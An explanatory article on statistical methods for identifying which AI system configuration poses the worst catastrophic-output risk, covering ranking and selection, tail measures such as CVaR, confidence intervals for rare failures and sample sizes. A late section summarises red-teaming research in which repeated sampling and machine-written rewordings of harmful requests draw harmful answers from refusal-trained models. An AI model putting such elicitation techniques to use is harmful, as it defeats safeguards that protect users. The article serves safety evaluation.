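# Selecting the AI system with the worst tail risk rather than the worst average

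## The problem of picking the worst system from samples

AI developers and their customers often have to choose among several versions of a system, and the versions can differ in how often they produce something catastrophic, such as working instructions for a weapon or a command that wipes a hospital's records. The version that behaves best on average may not produce the fewest catastrophic outputs. These outputs are also rare, so a test of ordinary length may turn up only a handful, or none. Most of the statistical tools for finding the worst system under these conditions come from research on computer simulation and from the theory of multi-armed bandits, a branch of machine learning about choosing among options with uncertain payoffs.

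Suppose a company has one language model in four configurations. Configuration A uses the default settings. B adds a long system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. C adds tools for browsing the web and running code, and D removes the filter that normally screens outputs. The company wants to know which configuration is most likely to cause a catastrophe. It can test 4,000 outputs, so it runs 1,000 trials, or test outputs, on each configuration. Reviewers count an output as a failure if it meets the company's definition of a catastrophe. They find no failures in A, one in B, none in C and three in D.

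System D looks worst, but four failures are weak evidence about four failure rates, where a failure rate is the probability that one trial ends in a failure. The company might have learned more by dividing the 4,000 trials differently.

### Getting the order right

Statisticians call this kind of task ranking and selection. Several alternatives have unknown means, and the aim is to identify the one with the largest or smallest. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, trace it to agricultural and clinical experiments of the 1950s. Once experimenters had shown that several grains did not all yield the same, they wanted to know which yielded most. Simulation researchers usually want the best design for a factory or a network, while the company wants the worst configuration, but the mathematics is the same. If a failure is scored as 1 and anything else as 0, the failure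 rate is the mean score.

Ranking systems can take far fewer trials than estimating their values precisely. Suppose reviewers grade outputs for severity from 0 to 100, and two configurations differ by 1 point on average, each with a standard deviation of 4. With 100 trials each, the sample averages are in the wrong order about 3.9% of the time. With 400 each, that falls to about 0.02%, although the standard error of the estimated difference has only halved. *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits* (Glynn and Juneja, 2015) shows that, for distributions without heavy tails, the chance of a false selection shrinks exponentially in the number of trials n, while the error of an estimated mean shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

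Selection procedures are usually judged by the probability of correct selection, which here is the chance of picking the system that is truly the worst. This measure counts all mistakes equally, so picking a system that is almost as risky as the worst is scored the same as picking the safest. Two other measures distinguish small mistakes from large ones. The probability of good selection is the chance of picking a system within a stated margin of the worst, and the expected opportunity cost is the average gap in risk between the chosen system and the worst.

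Researchers set up the problem in one of two ways. Under a fixed budget, the number of trials is given and the procedure should minimize the error probability. Under fixed confidence, which simulation researchers call fixed precision, the permitted error probability is given and the procedure should use as few trials as possible. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) describes fixed confidence as a question of when to stop and fixed budget as a question of how to divide resources.

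The company's 4,000 trials are a fixed budget. To see the other set-up, suppose that it wants a 95% chance of naming the configuration with the highest average severity. No finite number of trials can secure that if two averages may be arbitrarily close, so classical procedures ask for an indifference zone, the smallest difference worth detecting. The oldest procedure that Hong and colleagues review, published by Robert Bechhofer in 1954, assumes normally distributed scores with a common, known standard deviation σ. It takes

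n = 2h²σ² / ε²

trials from each system, rounded up, where ε is the indifference zone and h is a constant that depends on the number of systems and the confidence required. For four systems at 95%, h is about 2.062. With σ = 4 and ε = 1, that means 137 trials each, or 548 in all. The formula covers the hardest case, in which the leader is ahead of every rival by exactly ε. Later procedures save trials by dropping systems as they fall behind.

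Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, argue for a third set-up, which puts the cost of sampling and the cost of a wrong choice on one scale and minimises their sum. Nobody then has to choose 95% or 4,000 arbitrarily. This is difficult to apply to catastrophic outputs because somebody has to put a cost on the catastrophe.

Bandit researchers study the same problem as "best-arm identification". Each system is an "arm", named after the lever of a slot machine, and each trial is a "pull". Glynn and Juneja call the two problems identical. Hong and colleagues agree that the goal is the same but note that simulation researchers typically assume normally distributed samples with unknown variances, while bandit researchers assume samples that are bounded or have similarly thin tails. A yes-or-no failure label is bounded, so on this point the bandit assumptions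 fit the company's case better.

### The standard rule for averages

An equal split wastes trials on systems that are clearly out of the running. The best-known alternative is optimal computing budget allocation, or OCBA, which Chun-Hung Chen and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Call the system with the most extreme average so far the leader. Here that means the highest average severity, since the company is looking for the worst. Every other system is a rival. Each rival i receives trials in the proportion

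Nᵢ ∝ (σᵢ / dᵢ)²

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the rival's scores and dᵢ is the gap between its average and the leader's. A noisy rival needs more trials because its average is harder to pin down. A close rival needs more because a small error could swap the order, and the square makes this steep: half the gap means four times the trials.

The leader, with index 1, receives

N₁ = σ₁ × √( sum over rivals of (Nᵢ / σᵢ)² )

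Every rival is compared with the leader, so noise in the leader's average makes every comparison less precise. The number of trials the leader gets therefore grows with its standard deviation and with the number of trials its rivals get. With equal standard deviations and three equally close rivals, the leader would get √3, or about 1.7, times as many trials as each rival.

Suppose that reviewers can grade 400 outputs for severity, and that the true averages and standard deviations are as follows.

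| Configuration | Average severity | Standard deviation | Gap to leader | Relative weight | Trials out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 39 |
| B | 29 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 158 |
| C | 26 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 39 |
| D (leader) | 30 | 4 | – | 16.6 | 164 |

B and D get four-fifths of the budget because they are the main candidates for the worst system. A and C get equal shares because C has twice A's standard deviation but also twice its gap.

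The probability of correct selection is at least one minus the sum of the chances that each rival's sample average overtakes the leader's. *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same bound. With normal scores, an equal split of 100 trials per system gives a total error of at most about 3.9%. The OCBA split lowers this bound to about 1.6%.

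In practice, nobody knows the averages and standard deviations beforehand. The procedure therefore estimates them from a few samples of every system, puts the estimates into the formulas to allocate the next part of the sampling budget, and repeats with updated estimates until the budget runs out.

A ranking by averages can miss tail risk. In the same table, C has the lowest average severity but the widest spread. If the scores are normally distributed, about 2.3% of C's outputs score above 42, compared with about 0.13% of D's. C is then about seventeen times as likely as D to produce an output above 42, yet OCBA has allocated it 39 trials.

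### How fast samples tell two hypotheses apart

For failure rates, the gap and the standard deviation are clumsy measures of difficulty. A better one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one trial gives, on average, for the true distribution over a false one. If the true failure rate is p and the rival hypothesis is a rate of q, it is

KL(p, q) = p · ln(p / q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

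The logarithm in the first term is the evidence from a failure, and p is how often failures occur. The second term does the same for outputs without a failure. The divergence is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. It is not symmetric, so it matters which rate is the true one.

If the true rate is 10% and the hypothesis to reject is 20%, the divergence is about 0.037 per trial. If the true rate is 0.1% and the hypothesis is 0.2%, it is about 0.00031. The hypothesized rate is double the true rate in both cases, but each trial provides about 120 times less evidence in the second, because nearly every output is clean and a clean output is almost as likely under one rate as under the other. It takes roughly 690 clean outputs to offset the evidence from a single failure.

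Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, turn this into a limit that no procedure can beat. Take any fixed-confidence procedure that errs with probability at most δ, whatever the true rates are. The expected number of trials it spends on a rival with failure rate p, when the worst system has rate q, is at least

ln(1 / (2.4δ)) / KL(p, q)

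The proof compares the actual case with one in which that one rival is slightly worse than the current worst system. The right answer differs between the two cases, so the procedure must sample the rival enough to tell them apart. At δ = 5%, the minimum is about 58 trials for the common failures above and about 6,900 for the rare ones.

OCBA also gives rivals trials in inverse proportion to how much information each trial provides, as measured by the divergence. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by d, the divergence is d²/(2σ²), so the weight (σ/d)² is half the reciprocal of the divergence.

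The problem is harder for graded scores without an upper limit. Glynn and Juneja show that if the possible distributions have no ceiling and no other restriction, a procedure with a guaranteed error below one half can need infinitely many trials on average. Moving a tiny amount of probability to an extremely harmful output can raise the average by any amount while the divergence stays close to zero, so no realistic sample would show the change. Glynn and Juneja obtain similar results for quantiles (a quantile is the score that a stated share of outputs does not exceed). A guarantee therefore requires some assumption, such as a known limit on how heavy the tail is or a bounded scale, which yes-or-no failure labels have automatically.

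### What rare failures do to the rule

The derivation of OCBA assumes that the budget goes to infinity, so its split can be far from the best one when the budget is small. Cao and colleagues show this with three systems whose averages are 1, 2 and 3, all with a standard deviation of 6, where the goal is to find the system with the smallest average. They searched for the split of trials that gives the highest probability of correct selection. With 500 trials, the system with average 1 should get 43.6% of them and the system with average 3 should get 16.8%, roughly in line with OCBA. With 50 trials, the best split is close to equal. With 20 trials, the system with average 1 should get only 10% and the system with average 3 should get 55%.

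Whether a budget is large depends on how much evidence its trials provide. Measured by the divergence, 4,000 trials comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2% provide about as much evidence as 90 trials comparing neighbouring systems in that example. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that a near-equal split still works well for the company, which has thousands of outputs.

The estimated standard deviations cause more trouble. Wu and Zhou (2018), in *Analyzing and Provably Improving Fixed Budget Ranking and Selection Algorithms*, studied OCBA with a first stage of constant size; a common suggestion is 5 to 20 trials per system. The true best system may, by bad luck, start with a poor average and a very small estimated standard deviation. OCBA then gives it a tiny weight and no more trials, so the bad estimate never improves. Wu and Zhou call such a system "frozen". As a result, the error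 probability of OCBA with a constant first stage eventually falls more slowly than with an equal split. They restore the exponential decline by making the first stage grow in proportion to the total budget.

Their proof is for normal scores, and they accept that the equal split may overtake OCBA only at budgets so large that both methods' errors are negligible. When failures are rare, freezing is typical. A system with no observed failures has an estimated failure rate and standard deviation of zero, so its weight is (0/d)², which is zero for any nonzero gap d. After a first stage of 20 trials, a system that fails once in 500 trials shows no failures 96% of the time. If all four configurations fail at that rate or less, there is at least an 85% chance that none shows a failure. All the gaps are then zero too, and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

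The company's 1,000 trials per configuration do not solve this problem. If it paid for more trials and applied OCBA to its counts of 0, 1, 0 and 3, about 37% of the total would go to B, 63% to D and nothing to A or C. Yet a configuration with a true failure rate of 3 in 1,000, the rate observed for D, would show no failures in 1,000 trials about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would show none 37% of the time. A or C could therefore be the worst of the four, but the rule would never sample either again as long as D's observed failure rate stayed the highest. An equal split would keep sampling both. It is also less wasteful than it looks, since Wu and Zhou calculate that, for two systems with normal scores, its error shrinks at no less than half the exponential rate of the best fixed split.

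## Choosing what "worst" means

The company's reviewers only had to decide whether an output was a catastrophe, so the failure rate was enough to rank the four configurations. Once reviewers grade how harmful each output is, they can use the grades to rank systems in several ways, and two reasonable methods can rank different systems as the worst.

### Three tail measures

Write X for the severity score of one output, with 0 for a harmless output and higher numbers for worse ones. The failure rate is the probability that the score reaches a threshold t:

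p = P(X ≥ t)

The quantile at level α, which banks call value-at-risk, is

q = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α

If the 99% quantile is 20, at least 99% of outputs score 20 or less.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average severity of the worst 1 − α of outputs, so the 99% CVaR is the average over the worst 1%. Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja (2020), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures*, give a formula that still works when many outputs share the same score:

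CVaR = [ (P(X ≤ q) − α) · q + E(X; X > q) ] / (1 − α)

E(X; X > q) is the average severity over all outputs, with those that score q or less counted as zero. The outputs above q may make up less than the worst 1%, so the first term fills the remainder with outputs that score exactly q.

Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, reach the same number by solving a minimisation problem:

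CVaR = min over u of { u + E[max(X − u, 0)] / (1 − α) }

Here u is a trial value for the quantile. At the 99% level, raising u by a small step adds that step to the first term and subtracts 100 × P(X > u) times that step from the second. Raising u therefore lowers the total as long as more than 1% of outputs score above u, and the minimum lies where that share falls to 1%. This point is the quantile, as Deo and Murthy (2023) note in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks*. So one calculation gives both measures, which helps when a tester must estimate them from samples.

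### What each measure leaves out

A failure rate does not depend on how far outputs go beyond the threshold t. If t is 50, two systems that fail equally often have the same failure rate, even if one's failures all score 60 and the other's all score 100. Dahl and Huseby (2022), in *Environmental contours and optimal design*, make this point about power networks, where the number of customers who lose power matters as well as whether the supply fails.

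A quantile does not depend on how bad the scores beyond it are. If the 99% quantile is 20, the worst 1% of outputs could score 21 or 21 million. Quantiles are even less informative for yes-or-no failure labels. Dahl and Huseby show that the quantile of a fixed failure cost is the full cost if the failure probability exceeds the tail share 1 − α, and zero otherwise. At the 99% level, a system that fails once in 200 outputs and one that fails once in a million both have a quantile of zero.

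CVaR accounts for severity beyond the quantile, but only as an average. If every output in the worst 1% scores 10, the CVaR is 10. It is also 10 if a tenth of those outputs score 100 and the rest score 0. With yes-or-no labels, CVaR adds no information beyond the failure rate p, because it equals p / (1 − α) until p reaches the tail share, 1 − α, and equals 1 after that.

The quantile has one advantage over CVaR. Dahl and Huseby prove that if reviewers stretch or squeeze the severity scale without changing the order of the scores, the quantile changes in the same way as the scores. A ranking by quantiles therefore depends only on how the reviewers order the outputs by severity. Ranking by CVaR or the mean also requires someone to decide whether a catastrophe is 50 or 500 times as bad as a minor failure.

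The choice of measure makes no difference if the systems' scores come from a single one-parameter exponential family, such as normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues show that the mean, the quantile and CVaR all rise together in that case. The measures can disagree when the distributions differ in shape or spread, as they did for configuration C.

### Two systems that change places

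Take two new systems, A and B, unrelated to the company's configurations. Their outputs are harmless, mildly harmful (severity 1) or catastrophic (severity 100).

| | System A | System B | Worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of mild failures | 2% | 0.5% | A |
| Share of catastrophes | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | B |
| Mean severity | 0.021 | 0.015 | A |
| 99% quantile | 1 | 0 | A |
| 99% CVaR | 1.10 | 1.50 | B |

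The mean for A is 0.02 × 1 + 0.00001 × 100 = 0.021, and for B it is 0.005 × 1 + 0.0001 × 100 = 0.015. Mild failures make up 95% of A's mean, while catastrophes make up two-thirds of B's.

The 99% quantile is the smallest value that at least 99% of outputs do not exceed. Harmless outputs are only 97.999% of A's total, so its quantile is 1. They are 99.49% of B's total, so its quantile is 0.

For CVaR, fill the worst 1% from the top. In A, catastrophes take up 0.001% of all outputs and mild failures fill the other 0.999%:

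(0.00001 × 100 + 0.00999 × 1) / 0.01 = 1.099

In B, catastrophes take up 0.01% and mild failures 0.5%, which leaves 0.49% for harmless outputs:

(0.0001 × 100 + 0.005 × 1 + 0.0049 × 0) / 0.01 = 1.50

The minimisation formula gives the same results. For A, the minimum is at u = 1, which gives 1 + (0.00001 × 99) / 0.01 = 1.099. For B, the minimum is at u = 0, which gives 0.015 / 0.01 = 1.50.

If the aim is to avoid catastrophes, B is the worse system, since it produces ten times as many. CVaR ranks B as worse at the 99% level, but not at every level. The 95% CVaR is 0.42 for A and 0.30 for B, so A looks worse again, because the worst 5% of outputs includes all the mild failures of both systems. The order flips at a tail share of about 1.4%. At a tail share of 0.1%, the CVaR is 1.99 for A and 10.9 for B. At 1 in 100,000, it is 100 for both, because each system's tail contains only catastrophes.

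The score for a catastrophe matters too. If reviewers gave it 50 instead of 100, the 99% CVaR would be about 1.05 for A and 1.00 for B, so A would be worse. If they gave it more than 167, B would have the higher mean as well. Neither choice affects the catastrophe rate, but that rate depends on how the company distinguishes a catastrophe from a lesser failure.

A common shorthand for CVaR, "the average severity at or beyond the quantile", would also reverse the ranking. It gives 1.05 for A but only 0.015 for B, because B's quantile is 0 and the average therefore includes every output. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002), which uses another name for CVaR, explains that the shorthand is correct for continuous distributions but can fail when many outcomes share one value. Shared values are normal here because reviewers and automatic judges usually grade on a scale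 with a few steps.

### Why CVaR is called coherent

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a risk measure ought to have and used the word "coherent" for measures that have them all. Tasche (2002) lists them in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* for financial losses. For severity scores they come to this:

- Monotonicity: if one score is never lower than another, its risk is at least as high.
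- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every score by a positive constant multiplies the risk by the same constant.
- Translation invariance: adding a constant to every score adds it to the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of a sum is no more than the sum of the risks.

The quantile has the first three properties but can lack the fourth. Tasche gives an example of two independent investments, each with a 99% quantile loss of 98. Held together, they have a 99% quantile loss of about 203, which is more than 98 + 98.

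The same thing can happen with two outputs in one session. Suppose each output independently has a 0.6% chance of a failure with severity 1. The 99% quantile of each is 0, but about 1.2% of sessions contain at least one failure, so the 99% quantile of the session's total severity is 1. A tester who used this quantile to measure the outputs one at a time would miss the risk. The 99% CVaR is 0.6 for each output and about 1.004 for the session, which is less than the two outputs' sum of 1.2.

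CVaR is always subadditive. In the worst 1% of sessions by total severity, the first output cannot be more severe on average than it is in its own worst 1%, and the same is true of the second. The average total severity in those sessions therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two outputs' CVaRs.

Subadditivity matters less for choosing among systems than for a bank. A bank adds up the risks of everything it holds, but the company's configurations are alternatives, so nobody adds their risks. Subadditivity is useful when a tester measures the risks of a system's parts separately and wants an upper limit for the whole.

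A better reason to prefer CVaR here is that it responds to severity in the far tail. Acerbi and Tasche also prove that it changes smoothly with the level. A quantile can jump, as System B's does from 1 at the 99.99% level to 100 at any higher level. Bank regulators have adopted CVaR, and Wang and Zitikis (2020) call it the most important risk measure in banking practice.

CVaR shares the drawback that Glynn and Juneja found for averages. Agrawal and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee its selection without some limit on the tail. Their procedure for quantiles needs no such limit. A severity scale with a fixed maximum provides the limit for CVaR, but it treats all outcomes rated at the maximum as equally severe.

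### The unit of risk

A failure rate also needs a unit. One trial might be a single output, a query with one or more answers, or a whole session in which an agent takes many steps. A company may care most about an entire deployment. If each of n outputs fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Over 1,000 outputs, system A has about a 1% chance of causing at least one catastrophe and system B about a 9.5% chance. Over 100,000 outputs, the chances are 63% and more than 99.99%. Over a million, both systems are practically certain to cause one, so this probability no longer distinguishes them, but the expected numbers of catastrophes, 10 and 100, still do. A company that expects heavy use should therefore compare rates or expected numbers, unless it considers a hundred catastrophes no worse than one.

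Changing the unit can also change which configuration ranks worst. Suppose a configuration with tools produces 20 outputs per session and fails in 1 of 100,000 outputs, while one without tools produces one output per session and fails in 1 of 20,000. The configuration without tools is five times as risky per output, but the one with tools is about four times as risky per session, failing in roughly 1 of 5,000. This calculation assumes that outputs within a session fail independently, which is doubtful when each output builds on the last. Testing whole sessions avoids this assumption.

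Queries differ in risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines query risk as the probability that a model gives a harmful output to one fixed query. The failure rate is the average query risk over the stated distribution of queries if each query gets one answer.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish three ways to summarise query risks over a deployment. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one answer. If the query risks are p₁ to pₙ, it is

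1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The worst-query risk is the largest of these n query risks. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

Two systems can rank in opposite orders on these measures. Suppose one system always fails on 2% of queries and never on the others, while a second has a 0.1% chance of failing each time it answers any query. The first has an average query risk of 2%, twenty times that of the second. Its worst-query risk is 100% if the set includes any of those bad queries, compared with 0.1% for the second system. But if a tester asks every query 10,000 times, the first system fails at least once on 2% of them and the second on practically all of them.

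Ordinary users spread their requests over many queries, so the average reflects the harm they are likely to encounter. An attacker can search for the worst query and repeat it, which makes the first system the easier target even if most of its queries are safe.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues measured how much repeated sampling changes the results. They gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five open-weight models trained to refuse such requests. They used no jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

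Each model first gave one "greedy" answer per request, choosing the most probable next token (piece of text) at every step. It then gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. An automatic judge graded each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted answers graded 0.75 or higher as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
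|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each give five harmful greedy answers, but after 10,000 samples Llama is about ten percentage points worse. Angell and colleagues report that Llama answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen at first and that the order changed after 1,000 samples per request. They call the model "Llama-3.2-8B", which is not one of the five models, so they almost certainly meant Llama-3.1-8B.

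Another result in the same study supports the change in ranking. On a subset of 100 requests with 100 samples each, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of requests and Qwen to 17%. The difference is only six requests, but it is in the opposite direction from the result at 10,000 samples, probably because Llama's risk is spread more thinly over more requests.

This does not show which of the two is riskier in ordinary use. In the right-hand column, a request on which a model fails once in 10,000 answers counts the same as one on which it fails every time. The greedy column does not give an average either, because a greedy answer follows a fixed rule and may differ from what the model usually produces when it samples.

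Counting requests with at least one harmful answer also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, about 63% of requests that got only harmless answers would still count as failures after 10,000 samples each. The answers behind the large percentages therefore need checking, particularly where a request has only one or two marked harmful.

The wording of a request matters as much as the number of samples. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each request with the same meaning, and picked the one with the highest estimated query risk. With 100 samples each on the same subset of 100 requests, the share that drew a harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama and from 17% to 64% for Qwen. A test of worst-query risk that uses one wording per request can miss most of the harmful answers a persistent user would find.

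### Fixing the measure before the test

The right measure depends on the decision that the company has to make.

| Decision | Measure |
|---|---|
| Which system is most likely to cause a defined catastrophe? | Failure rate |
| Which system does the most harm in its worst cases, if grades of harm are credible? | CVaR |
| Does a system keep severity below a limit in at least 99% of cases? | 99% quantile |
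| Which system does the most total harm over many uses? | Mean severity |
| Which system is easiest to break for an attacker who can choose and repeat queries? | Worst-query risk |

The company wants to know which configuration is most likely to cause a catastrophe, so it should use the failure rate. If its configurations work in sessions of different lengths, it should count each whole session as one trial.

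The mean suits harms that the company can absorb as they occur, but a catastrophe can end its operation. Deo and Murthy point out that the usual argument for the mean relies on many similar repetitions, and that heavy early losses can end an operation before the results average out.

CVaR needs a tail share as well as a severity scale. The share should be small enough that common mild failures don't determine the ranking, but larger than every system's catastrophe rate, or the worst systems may tie. For A and B, 0.1% meets both conditions. A smaller share requires more test samples, and Deo and Murthy show that the number needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share.

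Before the first trial, the company should write down the definition of a failure or the severity scale, the measure and its level, the unit, and the distribution of queries. Someone who chose these after seeing the results for A and B could name either system as the worst and defend the choice with a respectable measure. Choosing CVaR in advance but leaving its level open would not prevent this, because the worst system at the 95% level is different from the worst at the 99% level.

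## How many failures a comparison needs

Having settled on the failure rate, the company needs to know whether its test can produce enough failures to compare. Ten failures in 10,000 trials and ten in 10 million give very different failure rates but about the same relative uncertainty, because that uncertainty depends mainly on the number of failures.

When failures are rare and independent, the number of failures in n trials approximately follows a Poisson distribution. Its only parameter is the expected number of failures, m = np, and the probability of exactly k failures is

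P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!

The standard deviation of the count is √m, so the typical relative error is √m / m = 1/√m. That is about 32% with 10 expected failures and 10% with 100. *A Machine-Learning-Based Importance Sampling Method to Compute Rare Event Probabilities* (Rao, Maulik and colleagues, 2020) gives the same result in terms of trials. Estimating a small probability p to a relative accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/(ε²p) trials, so the expected number of failures is on the order of 1/ε², whatever p is. In the paper's example, each simulation run takes ten minutes and the event has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Reaching an accuracy of 10% then takes two years if the simulations run one after another.

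### Exact intervals

*The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) introduced the standard way to express this uncertainty, which is a 95% interval for the failure rate. For k failures in n trials, the lower end is the failure rate at which k or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Ten failures in 10,000 trials give an interval of roughly 0.0005 to 0.0018. The upper end is almost four times the lower, and the company's results are much less precise than that.

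| Configuration | Failures in 1,000 trials | Exact 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 to 0.0037 |
| B | 1 | 0.00003 to 0.0056 |
| C | 0 | 0 to 0.0037 |
| D | 3 | 0.0006 to 0.0087 |

Many evaluations use a simpler interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that these 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in one set of tests with 100 questions. They miss it far more often when failures are rare, even with many trials. If a system fails on average once in 1,000 outputs and the company runs 1,000 trials, the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. The other 37% of tests find no failures, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0.

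Exact intervals avoid this. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains that their coverage never falls below the stated level and that some regulators require them for that reason. However, they are usually wider than they need to be.

### When there are no failures

A system with failure rate p gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

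p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If n trials produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". For A and C, this bound is 0.003, or 1 in 333. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

The table has 0.0037 for A and C because its intervals leave 2.5% at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at one end. The company should choose between the two methods before the test. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, warns that someone who switches methods after seeing the count can get less than 95% coverage.

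Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can suggest an unobserved side effect is more frequent than it is. The rule's upper bound depends only on the number of patients, so a small trial gives a high bound even for a harmless drug.

Tests of language models often use very few samples per prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) took three samples for each prompt-model pair, and 81.7% of the pairs had no failures. The rule of three needs more than about 30 trials, but an exact calculation for three samples without a failure gives a 95% upper bound of 63% on the failure rate. The pairs with no failures could easily include some where the model fails more than half the time. *Calibrated Predictive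 Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers unsafe outputs with a probability of about one in a million and a budget of ten samples per prompt, which gives about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing an unsafe output for a given prompt.

If neither system fails, the trials can't rank them, however large n is. After a million trials each without a failure, the company could be fairly confident that both failure rates are below 3 in a million, but one could still be a thousand times the other. That upper bound may be enough if any rate below it is acceptable, because then the company doesn't need a ranking.

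Ranking systems by upper bounds on their failure rates doesn't help. If A had no failures in 10,000 trials and C had none in 1,000, C's bound would be ten times A's only because C had a tenth of the trials.

### Separating two rates that differ by a factor of two

Suppose one system has a failure rate of p₁ = 0.002 and another p₂ = 0.001, and each gets n trials. The standard error of the difference between their observed rates is about

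√( (p₁ + p₂) / n )

A one-sided test at the 5% level calls the difference significant if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors. Setting the true difference equal to that threshold and solving for n gives

n = 1.645² · (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

This comes to about 8,100 trials for each system. For rates of 0.00002 and 0.00001, it comes to about 810,000 trials each. In both cases, the expected counts are about 16 failures for the system with the higher rate and 8 for the other.

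With these figures, the expected difference equals the test's threshold. The observed difference falls below that threshold about half the time, so the test has only 50% power. For 90% power, 1.645 becomes 1.645 + 1.282, and each system needs about 25,700 trials for the more common failures or 2.57 million for the rarer ones. In either case, the expected failure counts for the two systems are about 51 and 26.

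The smaller figure, 8,100 trials per system, is enough if the company only wants to pick the system that fails more often. It gives about a 95% chance of picking correctly, because the observed difference only has to be above zero rather than above the threshold. The company needs the larger figure if it also wants to convince someone who starts from the assumption that the systems are equal.

Picking the worst of four configurations means distinguishing it from the other three. If each of the others fails half as often, keeping the total chance of a wrong pick below 5% takes about 13,600 trials per configuration at the more common rates, and the company has 1,000 per configuration.

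Larger ratios are much easier to detect. If one system fails r times as often as the other, 90% power requires about

8.56 · (r + 1) / (r − 1)²

expected failures in the safer system, and r times as many in the riskier one.

| Ratio of failure rates | Expected failures, safer system | Expected failures, riskier system | Trials each if the safer rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 86 | 128 | 8.6 million |
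| 2 | 26 | 51 | 2.6 million |
| 3 | 9 | 26 | 860,000 |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 320,000 |

If the company's safer configuration fails once in 1,000 outputs, testing each configuration 1,000 times would reliably detect a difference only if the other fails at least about eleven times as often.

### Testing two counts

The normal approximation helps with planning, but a tester who already has two small counts can use an exact test. If two systems have equal failure rates and equal numbers of trials, each failure is equally likely to come from either one, like a fair coin toss. With k failures in total, k₁ of them from the suspected system, the one-sided p-value is the chance of at least k₁ heads in k tosses. If the numbers of trials differ, the chance of heads is the suspected system's share of the trials.

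D had three failures and A had none. If both systems were equally likely to fail, the chance that all three failures would be D's is 1/8, or 12.5%. B had one failure, and on the same assumption the chance that D would have at least three of the four failures is 5/16, or 31%. Both p-values are above 5%, so neither difference is significant. The smallest leads that would be significant are 5 to 0, 7 to 1, 9 to 2 and 10 to 3. No split of four or fewer failures is significant, since even 4 to 0 has a p-value of 6.25%.

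The company also chose to look at D because D had the most failures. If all four configurations had the same failure rate, at least three of the four failures would still occur in a single configuration about 20% of the time.

*PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how language models adapt to a user's state, contains a similar case. One condition had 6 safety failures in 72 cases, compared with 1 in 72 for the plain version. The coin-toss calculation gives a two-sided p-value of 12.5%. *PresenceBench* used Fisher's exact test, the equivalent for failures that are not so rare, and got 11.6%. Correcting for the other safety comparisons raised this to 57.9%, and the study rightly does not claim that the condition is less safe.

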